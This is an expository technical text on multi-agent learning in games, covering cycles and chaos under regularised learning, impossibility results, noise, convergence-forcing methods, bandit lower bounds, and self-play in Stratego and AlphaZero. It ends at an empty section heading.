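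*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that in continuous time these rules are recurrent in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use every move with positive probability. From almost every starting point, the strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began infinitely often, so they do not converge to the equilibrium. This holds even if the two players use different regularisers.

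The proof combines two facts. One is that the motion preserves volume. A player's payoffs depend on the opponent's strategy and not on the player's own, so no score feeds directly back on its own rate of change. If one takes a small cloud of starting points and follows all of them, the cloud may stretch and bend but its total volume stays the same. (The cloud here consists of score differences between moves, since only those affect the strategies.)

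The other fact is a conserved quantity. Let $x^*$ be the interior equilibrium, $h_i^*(s_i)$ the largest value of the expression in braces above, and

$$G=\sum_i\big[h_i^*(s_i)-\langle s_i,x_i^*\rangle\big].$$

Write $u$ for the first player's payoff, so that the second player's is $-u$. In the rate of change of $G$, the two players' current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum, which leaves

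$$\dot G=u(x_1,x_2^*)-u(x_1^*,x_2).$$

Both terms equal the payoff at the equilibrium, because an interior equilibrium strategy earns the same payoff against every opposing strategy, so $G$ never changes. For the replicator rule, $G$ equals, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and the players' strategies. The same quantity keeps a population on a closed loop in rock-paper-scissors. Because $G$ is fixed, the score differences also stay bounded.

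A cloud that moves around a bounded region without shrinking must eventually overlap places where it has already been. If its positions at successive times never overlapped, their total volume would eventually exceed the volume of the region. Henri Poincaré turned this idea into a theorem in 1890, while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues apply that theorem to learning.

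If no equilibrium uses every move, the players gradually abandon the moves that no equilibrium uses and then, in general, keep shifting among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. Learning is usually measured by average regret, which is how much better per unit of time a player would have done with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. This regret falls in proportion to $1/t$ whatever the opponent does, so low regret does not show that the strategies are settling.

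With finite steps, recurrence disappears. Cheung and Tao recount that multiplicative weights in zero-sum games moves towards the boundary, where players almost never use some of their actions, and fluctuates there irregularly without coming back. Volume now grows, and small errors grow with it. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* shows that with step size $\varepsilon$, an error grows by a factor of about 2.7 within on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. Cheung and Tao extend the result beyond zero-sum games to a set of two-player games with positive measure, so the chaos does not depend on the payoffs having exact values.

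In these theorems, however, "chaos" means only that trajectories from nearby starting points separate exponentially in the space of cumulative payoffs. Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent on $xy$ meets this definition because two trajectories move apart at the same rate as each spirals outward, even though a one-line formula gives the position at any step. The theorems alone therefore establish sensitivity to the starting point, but not that the strategies move in a complicated way.

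### Chaos in randomly generated games

Simulations of larger games do find complicated motion. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games with 50 moves per player by drawing the payoffs at random. Each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for every move and updates it by

$$Q_i(t+1)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t)+\sum_j\Pi_{ij}\,x_j(t),\qquad x_i(t)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_i(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k(t)}},$$

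where $\Pi_{ij}$ is the payoff of move $i$ against the opponent's move $j$, and $x_j$ is the probability that the opponent plays $j$. The parameter $\alpha$ is memory loss. At $\alpha=0$ a player weighs the whole past equally, and at $\alpha=1$ only the latest round counts. The parameter $\beta$ is the intensity of choice, which sets how strongly a player favours moves with high scores. Behavioural economists use rules of this family to describe how people learn in experiments.

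A third parameter, $\Gamma$, describes the game. It is the correlation between the two players' payoffs, equal to −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 when the payoffs are unrelated and 1 when the players always earn the same. Sanders and colleagues mapped out what typically happens for different values:

| Payoffs | Short memory (large $\alpha/\beta$) | Long memory (small $\alpha/\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed ($\Gamma<0$) | One fixed point | Mostly chaos |
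| Unrelated ($\Gamma\approx0$) | One fixed point | Limit cycles and chaos |
| Aligned ($\Gamma>0$) | One fixed point | Several fixed points |

In one of Galla and Farmer's chaotic runs, the probability of a given move occasionally rose enough for the player to use it often, but over long stretches it fell as low as $10^{-72}$. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point, so a long unsettled run does not prove that the players will never settle. The motion was most complicated when the correlation was about −0.6 and the players had long memories, and Galla and Farmer say they do not understand why.

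Sanders and colleagues asked what happens with more players. They calculated the boundary of the stable region for games with very many moves. When payoffs are unrelated, the players settle on a single fixed point only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}>\sqrt{(p-1)\,e},$$

where $p$ is the number of players and $e\approx2.718$. The threshold is about 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten. With opposed payoffs, too, the stable region shrinks as players join, and in the limit of infinitely many players it disappears.

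Simulations provide less evidence about games with many players than about two-player games, because a game with ten players and ten moves each requires a hundred billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues could simulate two-player games with 50 moves per player, but five-player games with only four moves per player. Their predicted boundary matched the two-player simulations well but the five-player simulations only roughly.

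The stable players settle because their short memories and weak responses to payoffs keep them from strongly favoring any move. The formulas for unrelated payoffs imply that, at the stability boundary, a move whose score is one standard deviation above the middle is about 2.7 times as likely as a middling move with two players, and only about 1.4 times as likely with ten. Learners that settle reliably in these games therefore play many moves with fairly similar probabilities. The fixed point they reach also generally differs from a Nash equilibrium, because a player who keeps forgetting never moves entirely to the best replies.

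Galla and Farmer's results apply only loosely to chess, their example of a game too complicated for its equilibrium to be a useful prediction. Their model uses random payoffs, which lack the regularity of a real game, where similar strategies tend to get similar results. Chess is also a two-player zero-sum game, and the model predicts that players of such games will settle if they have any memory loss. With three or more players, zero-sum games also become chaotic over a range of memory lengths.

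### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The results above concern particular learning rules. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on all rules that are deterministic, continuous and memoryless, meaning that the current strategies alone determine the next ones. In one two-player game with three moves per player, no such rule has exactly the Nash equilibria as its chain-recurrent points, which the paper uses to define where a rule leads. A point is chain recurrent if one can return to it by following the rule and making occasional jumps, however small the jumps have to be.

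The proof relies on the shape of the set of equilibria. In this game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. The space of all strategies has no hole, so a rule can't draw all of it smoothly onto the loop, just as a rubber disc can't be pulled onto its own rim without tearing, and some starting points must therefore fail to converge to an equilibrium.

The words "drew smoothly" matter because the theorem excludes only a strong kind of convergence, in which players approach the whole connected set of equilibria uniformly. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom also worked on the original theorem, point this out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. Consider a rule that picks one equilibrium in advance, moves the players straight towards it, and stops if they meet another equilibrium on the way. Under this rule, every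 starting point leads to an equilibrium in every game, but the rule still fails the theorem's test. A small jump could push the players off the loop of equilibria, the rule would carry them across to the chosen equilibrium, and further small jumps along the loop could take them back. The points they crossed are therefore chain recurrent without being equilibria. The theorem rules out convergence that withstands small disturbances, but leaves open whether each path ends at an equilibrium.

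The game is also degenerate, meaning its set of equilibria depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and in those the straight-line rule passes even the strict test. Milionis and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching strategy. This version applies to a positive-measure set of games and, with payoffs between 0 and 1, holds for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09. But it excludes only rules whose chain-recurrent points are the entire set of approximate equilibria, not rules that converge to an exact equilibrium inside that set.

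The straight-line rule can't be used for learning because it requires knowing the equilibrium in advance. In the journal version of the theorem, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) conjecture that the real obstacle in non-degenerate games is computational difficulty. Biggar and colleagues make this precise by conjecturing that if some rule always converges to an equilibrium and each step takes only polynomial time, then P = PPAD, even if the rule needs an enormous number of steps. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, including finding a Nash equilibrium, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves all of them.

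They prove that the straight-line rule would have this consequence if its steps were easy to compute, and that a second, more elaborate rule would have another consequence that is just as unlikely. They also show that the general conjecture may be hard to settle, because a standard type of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and examines only the steps it produces, probably cannot succeed.

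Several algorithms still provably reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The theorem also does not apply to rules that use chance or remember past play. Some random rules converge with near certainty to approximate equilibria in every game.

### What noise changes

Ordinary randomness tends to push learners away from mixed equilibria. Real training is noisy because learners estimate their payoffs from samples. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds continuous random disturbances of size $\sigma$ to the game with losses $xy$ and $-xy$. The squared distance from the equilibrium stays constant without noise, but with noise it grows on average by $2\sigma^2$ per unit of time. With $\sigma=0.1$, a squared distance of 1 becomes 3 on average after 100 units of time. Chance sometimes brings the learners closer to the equilibrium, but the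 average time they take to get closer than they started is infinite.

By contrast, learners stay near the equilibrium when the game itself pulls them towards it. If the losses are $x^2/2$ and $y^2/2$, each learner heads for zero regardless of the other, and the same noise leaves them fluctuating at a typical distance of $\sigma$ from the equilibrium. Lotidis and colleagues prove more generally that play concentrates near the equilibrium in strongly monotone games, where the payoffs pull learners towards it from every direction, and drifts away in games such as $xy$, where there is no such pull. A learning rate that shrinks over time can restore convergence in strongly monotone games, but it makes learning very slow.

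In games with a finite list of moves, learners drift towards pure strategies rather than to infinity. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) summarise this result in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* as "uncertainty favors extremes". They show that under follow-the-regularised-leader with persistent noise, in any game and at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time, and does so infinitely often. If the strategies converge, they can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium.

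Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, so noisy learners of this kind never settle in it. They also lose the recurrence of noiseless learners. On average they drift to the edge of the strategy space, where a player may use almost nothing but rock for a while, then almost nothing but paper, in an order that depends on chance. An opponent who notices which move the player currently favours can easily exploit this. A learner that always best-responds to its own last strategy can be exploited in a similar way, but the noisy learner's next favourite is harder to predict.

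### What cycles and chaos offer an observer

After seeing the six outcomes in Shapley's game once, an observer knows the order of all later ones, as with the three-step cycle in rock-paper-scissors. The observer still has to learn when the players will switch, but can soon predict that too, because the ratio between the lengths of successive runs is constant.

Chaotic learners stay unpredictable for longer. *The Evolution of Uncertainty of Learning in Games* studies an observer who knows the learning rule but knows the players' starting state only roughly. It measures the observer's uncertainty with differential entropy, a version of Shannon's entropy for continuous quantities that rises as the range of possible states spreads out. For multiplicative weights and related rules in zero-sum games, this entropy grows linearly with time, so the observer has to gather additional bits at a steady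 rate to keep track of the players.

In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent on $xy$ with step size $\eta$, each step multiplies areas by $1+\eta^2$ and so adds $\log_2(1+\eta^2)$ bits of entropy. At $\eta=0.1$ that is about 0.014 bits per step, or 1.4 bits in 100 steps. If the learners take turns updating, areas stay the same and the entropy doesn't grow.

*Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games* (Feng, Piliouras and Wang, 2024) shows that predictions can deteriorate even when entropy stays constant. The paper followed 400 nearby starting points for one rock-paper-scissors player while both players used multiplicative weights and took turns. The points soon scattered over the whole range of strategies, and the variance in the probability of one move grew 400-fold. This can happen because a region can keep the same volume while stretching across nearly the whole range of strategies. The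 paper therefore recommends tracking variances and covariances alongside entropy.

The learning rule and the exact initial strategies determine everything that follows, so the extra bits are about the starting point, whichever measure is used. By watching, the observer in effect learns more decimal places of the initial strategies. These help in following this run but are no use in another game.

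Galla and Farmer note that when chaotic play has only a few effective dimensions, an observer can forecast it by finding similar moments in the past and looking at what came next. With many dimensions, close matches are so rare that no realistic amount of data is enough. They conjecture, but have not proved, that some games are unlearnable because every learning algorithm would end in high-dimensional chaos. Even in their high-dimensional runs, periods of calm and periods of large swings in the players' payoffs tended to persist, so an observer could roughly predict the size of payoff changes without predicting their direction.

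These learners never add to their options. A player with 50 moves still has the same 50 after a million rounds, and only their probabilities change. Under the exponential rule, those probabilities are always positive. To describe chess in the same way, we would have to treat every complete plan for playing the game as a separate move, and no learner could list them all or keep a score for each. A chess program can therefore come across plans it has never represented before. These models exclude that kind of novelty by construction.

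## Methods that force convergence, and the information they give up

In two-player zero-sum games, fairly small changes to these learning rules make play settle at an equilibrium. Such changes include averaging the strategies the learners have used, having each learner look a step ahead before it moves, and penalising learners for straying from a reference strategy. How much information the learners lose by settling depends on what they can observe.

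### Averaging past strategies

Averaging lets the learners keep circling and takes the average of their strategies as the result. Suppose the players use strategies $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and $y_1,\dots,y_T$, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. Their total regrets, each measured against the best fixed move in hindsight, are

$$R_x=\max_i\sum_t(Ay_t)_i-\sum_t x_t^{\top}Ay_t,\qquad R_y=\sum_t x_t^{\top}Ay_t-\min_j\sum_t(A^{\top}x_t)_j.$$

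Adding the two cancels the payoffs that the players actually received. Dividing by $T$ then gives

$$\frac{R_x+R_y}{T}=\max_i(A\bar y)_i-\min_j(A^{\top}\bar x)_j,$$

which is the duality gap of the averages. Any two learners whose average regret tends to zero therefore have averages that approach equilibrium, whatever their current strategies do. Standard rules keep regret below a constant times $\sqrt T$, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$.

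Averaging strategies is easy when each is a short list of probabilities, but harder when each is a neural network, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their strategies. One can instead store every past network, which takes a lot of memory, or train another network to imitate the average strategy, which introduces errors.

Many researchers average a network's parameters over training, with more weight on recent ones, although no theorem guarantees that the averaged network approaches equilibrium. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) did this for a real-time strategy game with hidden information in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, and the averaged network was consistently stronger than the current one.

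### Looking ahead

The extragradient method makes the current strategies converge. Each learner takes a tentative step, measures the gradient at the point where both tentative steps lead, then goes back and takes the real step with that gradient. In the game with losses $xy$ and $-xy$, the tentative point is $\hat x=x-\eta y$, $\hat y=y+\eta x$, and the real step gives

$$x'=x-\eta\hat y=(1-\eta^2)x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta\hat x=(1-\eta^2)y+\eta x.$$

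Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2+y'^2=\big[(1-\eta^2)^2+\eta^2\big](x^2+y^2)=(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)(x^2+y^2).$$

The factor is below 1 for any step size between 0 and 1. At $\eta=0.1$ it is 0.9901, so the distance from equilibrium falls to about 61% of its starting value after 100 steps and 0.7% after 1,000. Plain simultaneous steps spiral outwards, but this method converges because it uses the gradient from a little further round the circle, which points slightly inwards.

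Optimistic methods save the extra gradient measurement by assuming that the next payoffs will resemble the last ones. In optimistic Hedge, a version of multiplicative weights, each player counts the latest payoffs twice:

$$x_t(i)\propto\exp\Big(\eta\Big[\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}g_s(i)+g_{t-1}(i)\Big]\Big),$$

where $g_s(i)$ is the payoff that move $i$ would have earned in round $s$. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and suitable learning rates, the two players' total regret never exceeds $2(\ln m+\ln n)+1$, where $m$ and $n$ are their numbers of moves. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, proves that this bound is essentially exact for the learning rates behind it. In rock-paper-scissors it is about 5.4, so after 1,000 rounds the averages have a duality gap of at most 0.0054.

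Regret matching, the rule used in many poker programs, also has a lookahead version whose current strategies converge. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, trace this convergence to the step size, which is the inverse of the size of the accumulated regrets. These regrets grow to a finite limit, so the step size settles too. They prove that play converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. Near a unique equilibrium, the gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round if the limiting step size is small enough. They tested 216 random games and could resolve the limit numerically in 184, all of which met this condition.

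Noise weakens the basic extragradient method. Suppose each gradient measurement on $xy$ has an independent error of size $\sigma$. Each step then removes a fraction of about $\eta^2$ of the squared distance and adds about $2\eta^2\sigma^2$, so the learners stay at a typical distance of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ however small the steps are. Taking a long tentative step and then a short real one helps, because shortening the real step then reduces the noise faster than it reduces the inward pull. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* studies a rule with similarly unequal steps, although without noise. The rule converges at a geometric rate, meaning the gap shrinks by a constant factor each round, but it loses the usual protection against other opponents, since its average regret does not tend to zero against some of them.

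### Regularising towards a reference strategy

Regularisation changes the payoffs instead of the timing of the steps. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics. If a player chooses move $a$ and the opponent chooses $b$, the player's payoff $r$ becomes

$$r-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\eta\log\frac{\rho(b)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(b)},$$

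where $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the two players' strategies and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ their reference strategies. Players thus pay for using a move more often than their reference does, and the payment goes to the opponent, so the game stays zero-sum.

The players then follow the replicator rule. In an unmodified game with an interior equilibrium, their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium never changes. The modified game has a single fixed point, and the divergence $H$ from that point satisfies $\dot H\le-\eta H$. With $\eta=0.2$, $H$ at least halves every 3.5 units of time.

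This fixed point is a compromise between the reference and good play, not an equilibrium of the original game, so the method makes it the new reference and starts again. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Both references start at 99.9% heads. With $\eta=0.2$, one player shows heads 89.6% of the time at the first fixed point and the other 26.3%. Solving the same equations again gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives 48% and 50%, close to the equilibrium of 50% each. A larger $\eta$ makes each round converge faster but keeps its fixed point closer to the old reference, so the method may need more rounds.

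### How fast play can converge

Convergence rates depend on what the players observe. With full feedback, each player learns the exact expected payoff of every move against the opponent's current strategy. With bandit feedback, a player sees only a noisy payoff for the move just played. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, add a case in which players also see each other's moves. The best guarantees for the duality gap after $t$ rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, are these:

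| What a player observes | Average strategies | Current strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact payoff of every move | $t^{-1}$ | $t^{-1}$ |
| Noisy payoff of the move played | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation, $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability |
| Noisy payoff and the opponent's move | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability |

Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 100 rounds at a rate of $t^{-1}$, 10,000 at $t^{-1/2}$, a million at $t^{-1/3}$ and 100 million at $t^{-1/4}$.

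With full feedback, players can reach the $t^{-1}$ rate by running optimistic Hedge in the background and playing its running average, an approach that Tsuchiya refines. Because payoffs are linear, a player can recover what the background strategies would have earned in round $t$ from $Ay_t=t\,A\bar y_t-(t-1)\,A\bar y_{t-1}$. This formula multiplies any error in the observed payoffs by about $t$, so it relies on exact feedback.

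Some methods converge geometrically, which is eventually faster than $t^{-1}$, but the factor that multiplies the error at each step depends on the game and can be very close to 1. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* gives $t^{-1/2}$ as the best rate that holds for all games, based on work on extragradient and optimistic gradient methods. Playing the running average converges faster than $t^{-1/2}$.

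### When convergence removes the signal

With bandit feedback, the slower rates for current strategies are unavoidable. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove this with games in which the row player loses one point with these probabilities:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
| Row 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The row player wants to lose as rarely as possible, and the column player wants the opposite. Nobody tells them whether $\varepsilon$ is positive or negative. In equilibrium, the column player chooses each column with probability one half in either case, but the row player chooses row 1 with probability $1/(2-6\varepsilon)$. That is about 59% if $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 43% if $\varepsilon=-0.05$, so the row player has to find out which game it is playing.

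Suppose the column player chooses column 1 with probability $1/2+\delta$. The row player's chances of losing are then

$$\text{row 1: }\tfrac12+\tfrac{\delta}{3}-2\delta\varepsilon,\qquad\text{row 2: }\tfrac12-\tfrac{\delta}{3}.$$

Only row 1 gives evidence about $\varepsilon$, and changing the sign of $\varepsilon$ changes its chance of losing by $4\delta\varepsilon$. At the column player's equilibrium, $\delta=0$, so both rows lose exactly half the time in both games. The row player could then play forever without learning anything about $\varepsilon$.

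Telling apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by a small amount $d$ takes on the order of $1/d^2$ tosses. If the difference varies from round to round, the sum of its squares has to reach a constant. The row player therefore needs, up to constant factors,

$$\varepsilon^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t^2\gtrsim1.$$

If the column player keeps deviating as far as possible, with $\delta_t=\pm1/2$, the sum is $T/4$ and the row player needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

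If the column player must converge, with $|\delta_t|=t^{-a}$ for some $a$ below 1/2, the sum grows like $T^{1-2a}$. After $T$ rounds, the row player can then detect $\varepsilon$ only if it is larger than about $T^{-(1/2-a)}$. A row player who cannot tell the games apart has a gap of order $|\varepsilon|$ in at least one of them, so faster convergence by the column player forces slower convergence by the row player. Both can converge at the rate $T^{-a}$ only if $a\le 1/2-a$, which makes $T^{-1/4}$ the fastest rate they can share. At that rate, the sum is about $2\sqrt T$, and the row player needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that means roughly 100 million rounds instead of 10,000.

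Rare but large deviations allow faster convergence if only the expected gap matters. Suppose the column player deviates fully with probability $t^{-a}$ and otherwise plays the equilibrium. The expected gap is still of order $t^{-a}$, but the sum of squared deviations now grows like $T^{1-a}$. The same balancing gives $a=1/3$. Fiegel and colleagues match this rate, up to logarithms. In their method, both players use a random number shared at the start to explore in the same rounds, and otherwise play their best estimates.

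The average strategies avoid the problem because a player's deviations can cancel in the average while still giving the opponent information. With full feedback, the signal also shrinks near equilibrium, but players can observe even tiny payoff differences exactly, so the slowdown comes from convergence and noise together.

As long as the column player stays at one half, all of the row player's strategies do equally well, so not knowing $\varepsilon$ does no harm. It hurts the row player only if the column player deviates in a way that exploits this ignorance.

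### What seeing the opponent's moves restores

The lower bound assumes that the row player never sees which column the opponent chose. In row 1, the chance of losing is $2/3-\varepsilon$ against column 1 and $1/3+\varepsilon$ against column 2. If the opponent chooses each column half the time, the overall chance of losing is $1/2$ for any $\varepsilon$. A row player who sees the opponent's moves can tally losses separately for each column, so about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough even with $\delta=0$. For $\varepsilon=\pm0.05$, seeing both the column and the payoff in a round of row 1 initially gives about 0.008 bits of information about which game is being played, while seeing only the payoff gives none.

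Hait and colleagues prove that players who see each other's moves can reach the $t^{-1/2}$ rate in every zero-sum matrix game with bounded payoffs. Their algorithm divides play into periods that double in length. At the start of each period, it estimates the payoff matrix from the previous period. It then solves the estimated game with an added penalty, which grows without limit as the probability of any move approaches zero, and plays that solution for the whole period.

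The penalty is there because players also stop learning about moves they abandon. Consider this game, where the entries are the row player's losses and $\varepsilon$ is small, positive and unknown:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\1&0&-\varepsilon\\0&\varepsilon&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If both players always choose their third move, they see only zeros. The duality gap for that combination is $2\varepsilon$, but to measure $\varepsilon$, one player has to choose the second move while the other chooses the third. Those combinations have a gap of $1+\varepsilon$, so an algorithm that quickly discards combinations that look bad would never measure $\varepsilon$. Mixing in some uniformly random play avoids this problem, but Hait and colleagues prove only a $t^{-1/4}$ rate for that simple approach.

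The payoffs of moves that both players still use can therefore be learned even after convergence, though not by a learner that sees only its own results. No one can learn the payoffs of moves that the players have abandoned. In self-play, one program controls both sides and can record every move, so a designer can often recover the payoffs of moves still in use. Learning the payoffs of abandoned moves requires the learners to keep trying moves that currently seem bad.

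### Regularised self-play in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see where the opposing pieces are but not what they are, and generally learn a piece's rank only when it fights. The game is far too large to write out as a payoff matrix.

Perolat and colleagues applied Regularised Nash Dynamics to a neural network to train DeepNash, a DeepMind program that plays without search. They kept $\eta$ at 0.2 and replaced the reference after every 10,000 training steps at first and as many as 100,000 later. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online platform, and came third in its rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs. The network gave every legal move some probability, so an opponent could make waiting moves until DeepNash blundered.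 To fix this, the researchers added a final phase of training that filtered out moves with very low probability.

Perolat and colleagues say DeepNash converged to an approximate equilibrium, but they measured only its playing strength. Measuring exploitability requires finding a best response, which they call computationally intractable in Stratego. Without a stated error, "approximate equilibrium" means little, because any pair of strategies qualifies if the allowed error is large enough.

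*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that keeps the reference fixed and gradually weakens the penalty for departing from it. For moves, the reference picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. Over the run, the penalty's weight falls from 0.05 to about 0.002, and the learning rate falls 20-fold. Large steps early on make learning fast while the strong penalty damps any cycling, and smaller steps later keep play stable as the penalty weakens.

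Weakening the penalty too fast brought quick gains at first, but the network's policy entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, collapsed. Sokota and colleagues describe this as "depleting its capacity to learn thereafter", and it often made the program easy to exploit. A likely reason, as in the three-move game above, is that a program that has almost stopped choosing a move gets almost no data about it.

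| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Search during play | None | 1,000 simulated continuations per move |
| Main result against people | 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Pim Niemeijer |

Sokota and colleagues estimated the cost of DeepNash, relying partly on the DeepNash paper's corresponding author's recollection of how long training took. They also argue that DeepNash's opponents on Gravon were far from the top level, because most players had left the site by 2022. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, including a loss to Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

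The match against Niemeijer was a tougher test of exploitability than most. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the games, he knew that the program's strategy would not change and could look for weaknesses across the series. He had three weeks and earned a bonus for every win or draw. Still, 20 games against one expert cannot show that the program has no weaknesses.

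Search also raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67%. Regularisation mattered here too. Without a penalty for departing from the network's own choices, search lowered the rating to 1733, because it exploited quirks of the network that other opponents did not share. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per player, the network without search beat three of the four top-ranked players over 50 games each. The closest result was 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws against Niemeijer.

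Sokota and colleagues tracked Elo against a fixed opponent and played 22 saved versions of the program against each other, with at least 2,000 games per pair, but they did not measure convergence either. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, which is good evidence against the kind of cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors. But a program can keep beating its predecessors while remaining far from equilibrium. A slowdown in learning would not have proved that play was settling, because the falling learning rate makes the policy change less anyway.

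A program can also achieve strong results without a method designed for convergence. Straka and colleagues trained one with plain policy-gradient self-play, which makes moves more likely when they lead to better results than expected. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

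## How self-play improves in board games and where it levels off

In chess, Go and Hex, unlike Stratego, both players can see the whole position. Some move is always at least as good as every other, so a perfect player never needs to randomise, and self-play does not have to find the right mix of moves as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Programs that learn these games by self-play improve enormously before their progress slows. It may slow because the program already plays almost perfectly, in which case there is little left to learn. It may also slow while there is still more to learn, because the program's network or search is too small or because its games no longer reach positions it could learn from.

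### One AlphaZero training step

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the result, on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and 1 is a win. The search improves on these estimates by looking ahead. In training, it ran 800 simulations for every move (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

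Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. At each step along the line, the search picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached through move $a$, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that move, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried. The search's own recommendation, $\pi(a)$, is the share of simulations that went to each move.

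AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides in proportion to $\pi$ until the game ends with a result $z$. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi(a)\log p(a)+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the prediction towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the positions after it look so good that the search uses 60% of its simulations to explore the sacrifice. Training raises the 5% towards 60%, and the next search starts from this better guess.

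### Where the update comes to rest

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the search's recommendation approximately solves

$$\max_y\Big\{\sum_a q(a)\,y(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,y)\Big\},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad y(a)=\frac{\lambda\,p(a)}{\alpha-q(a)}.$$

Here $q(a)$ is the search's estimate of the value of move $a$, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search gets longer. The network's own probabilities play a role similar to that of the moving reference strategy in Regularised Nash Dynamics.

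Suppose a position has two moves, the network gives each a probability of 50%, and the search values them at 0.1 and 0. With $\lambda=0.1$, the search raises the better move to 71%. If the network learns the new probabilities exactly and the search's values stay the same, the next two rounds raise it to 84% and 92%. If the two moves had equal values, the formula would leave their probabilities unchanged, whatever they were.

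Policy learning stops once the search no longer changes the network's choices in the positions that come up. Value learning stops once predictions match the average results from those positions. The loss can still be well above zero. For example, if a position leads to a win (+1) half the time and a loss (−1) half the time, the best prediction is 0, and the squared error is 1 in every game.

Such a fixed point need not be perfect play. The search relies on the network's evaluations, so it can miss a mistake that only shows up further ahead than it searches. It may also never try a good move to which the network assigns a very low probability. With $c=1$ and 800 simulations, the search tries a move that starts with a value 0.5 below the best one only if the network gives it a probability of about 2% or more. AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search to make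 such omissions less likely. Positions that never occur in its games have no direct effect on training.

### What the training curves show

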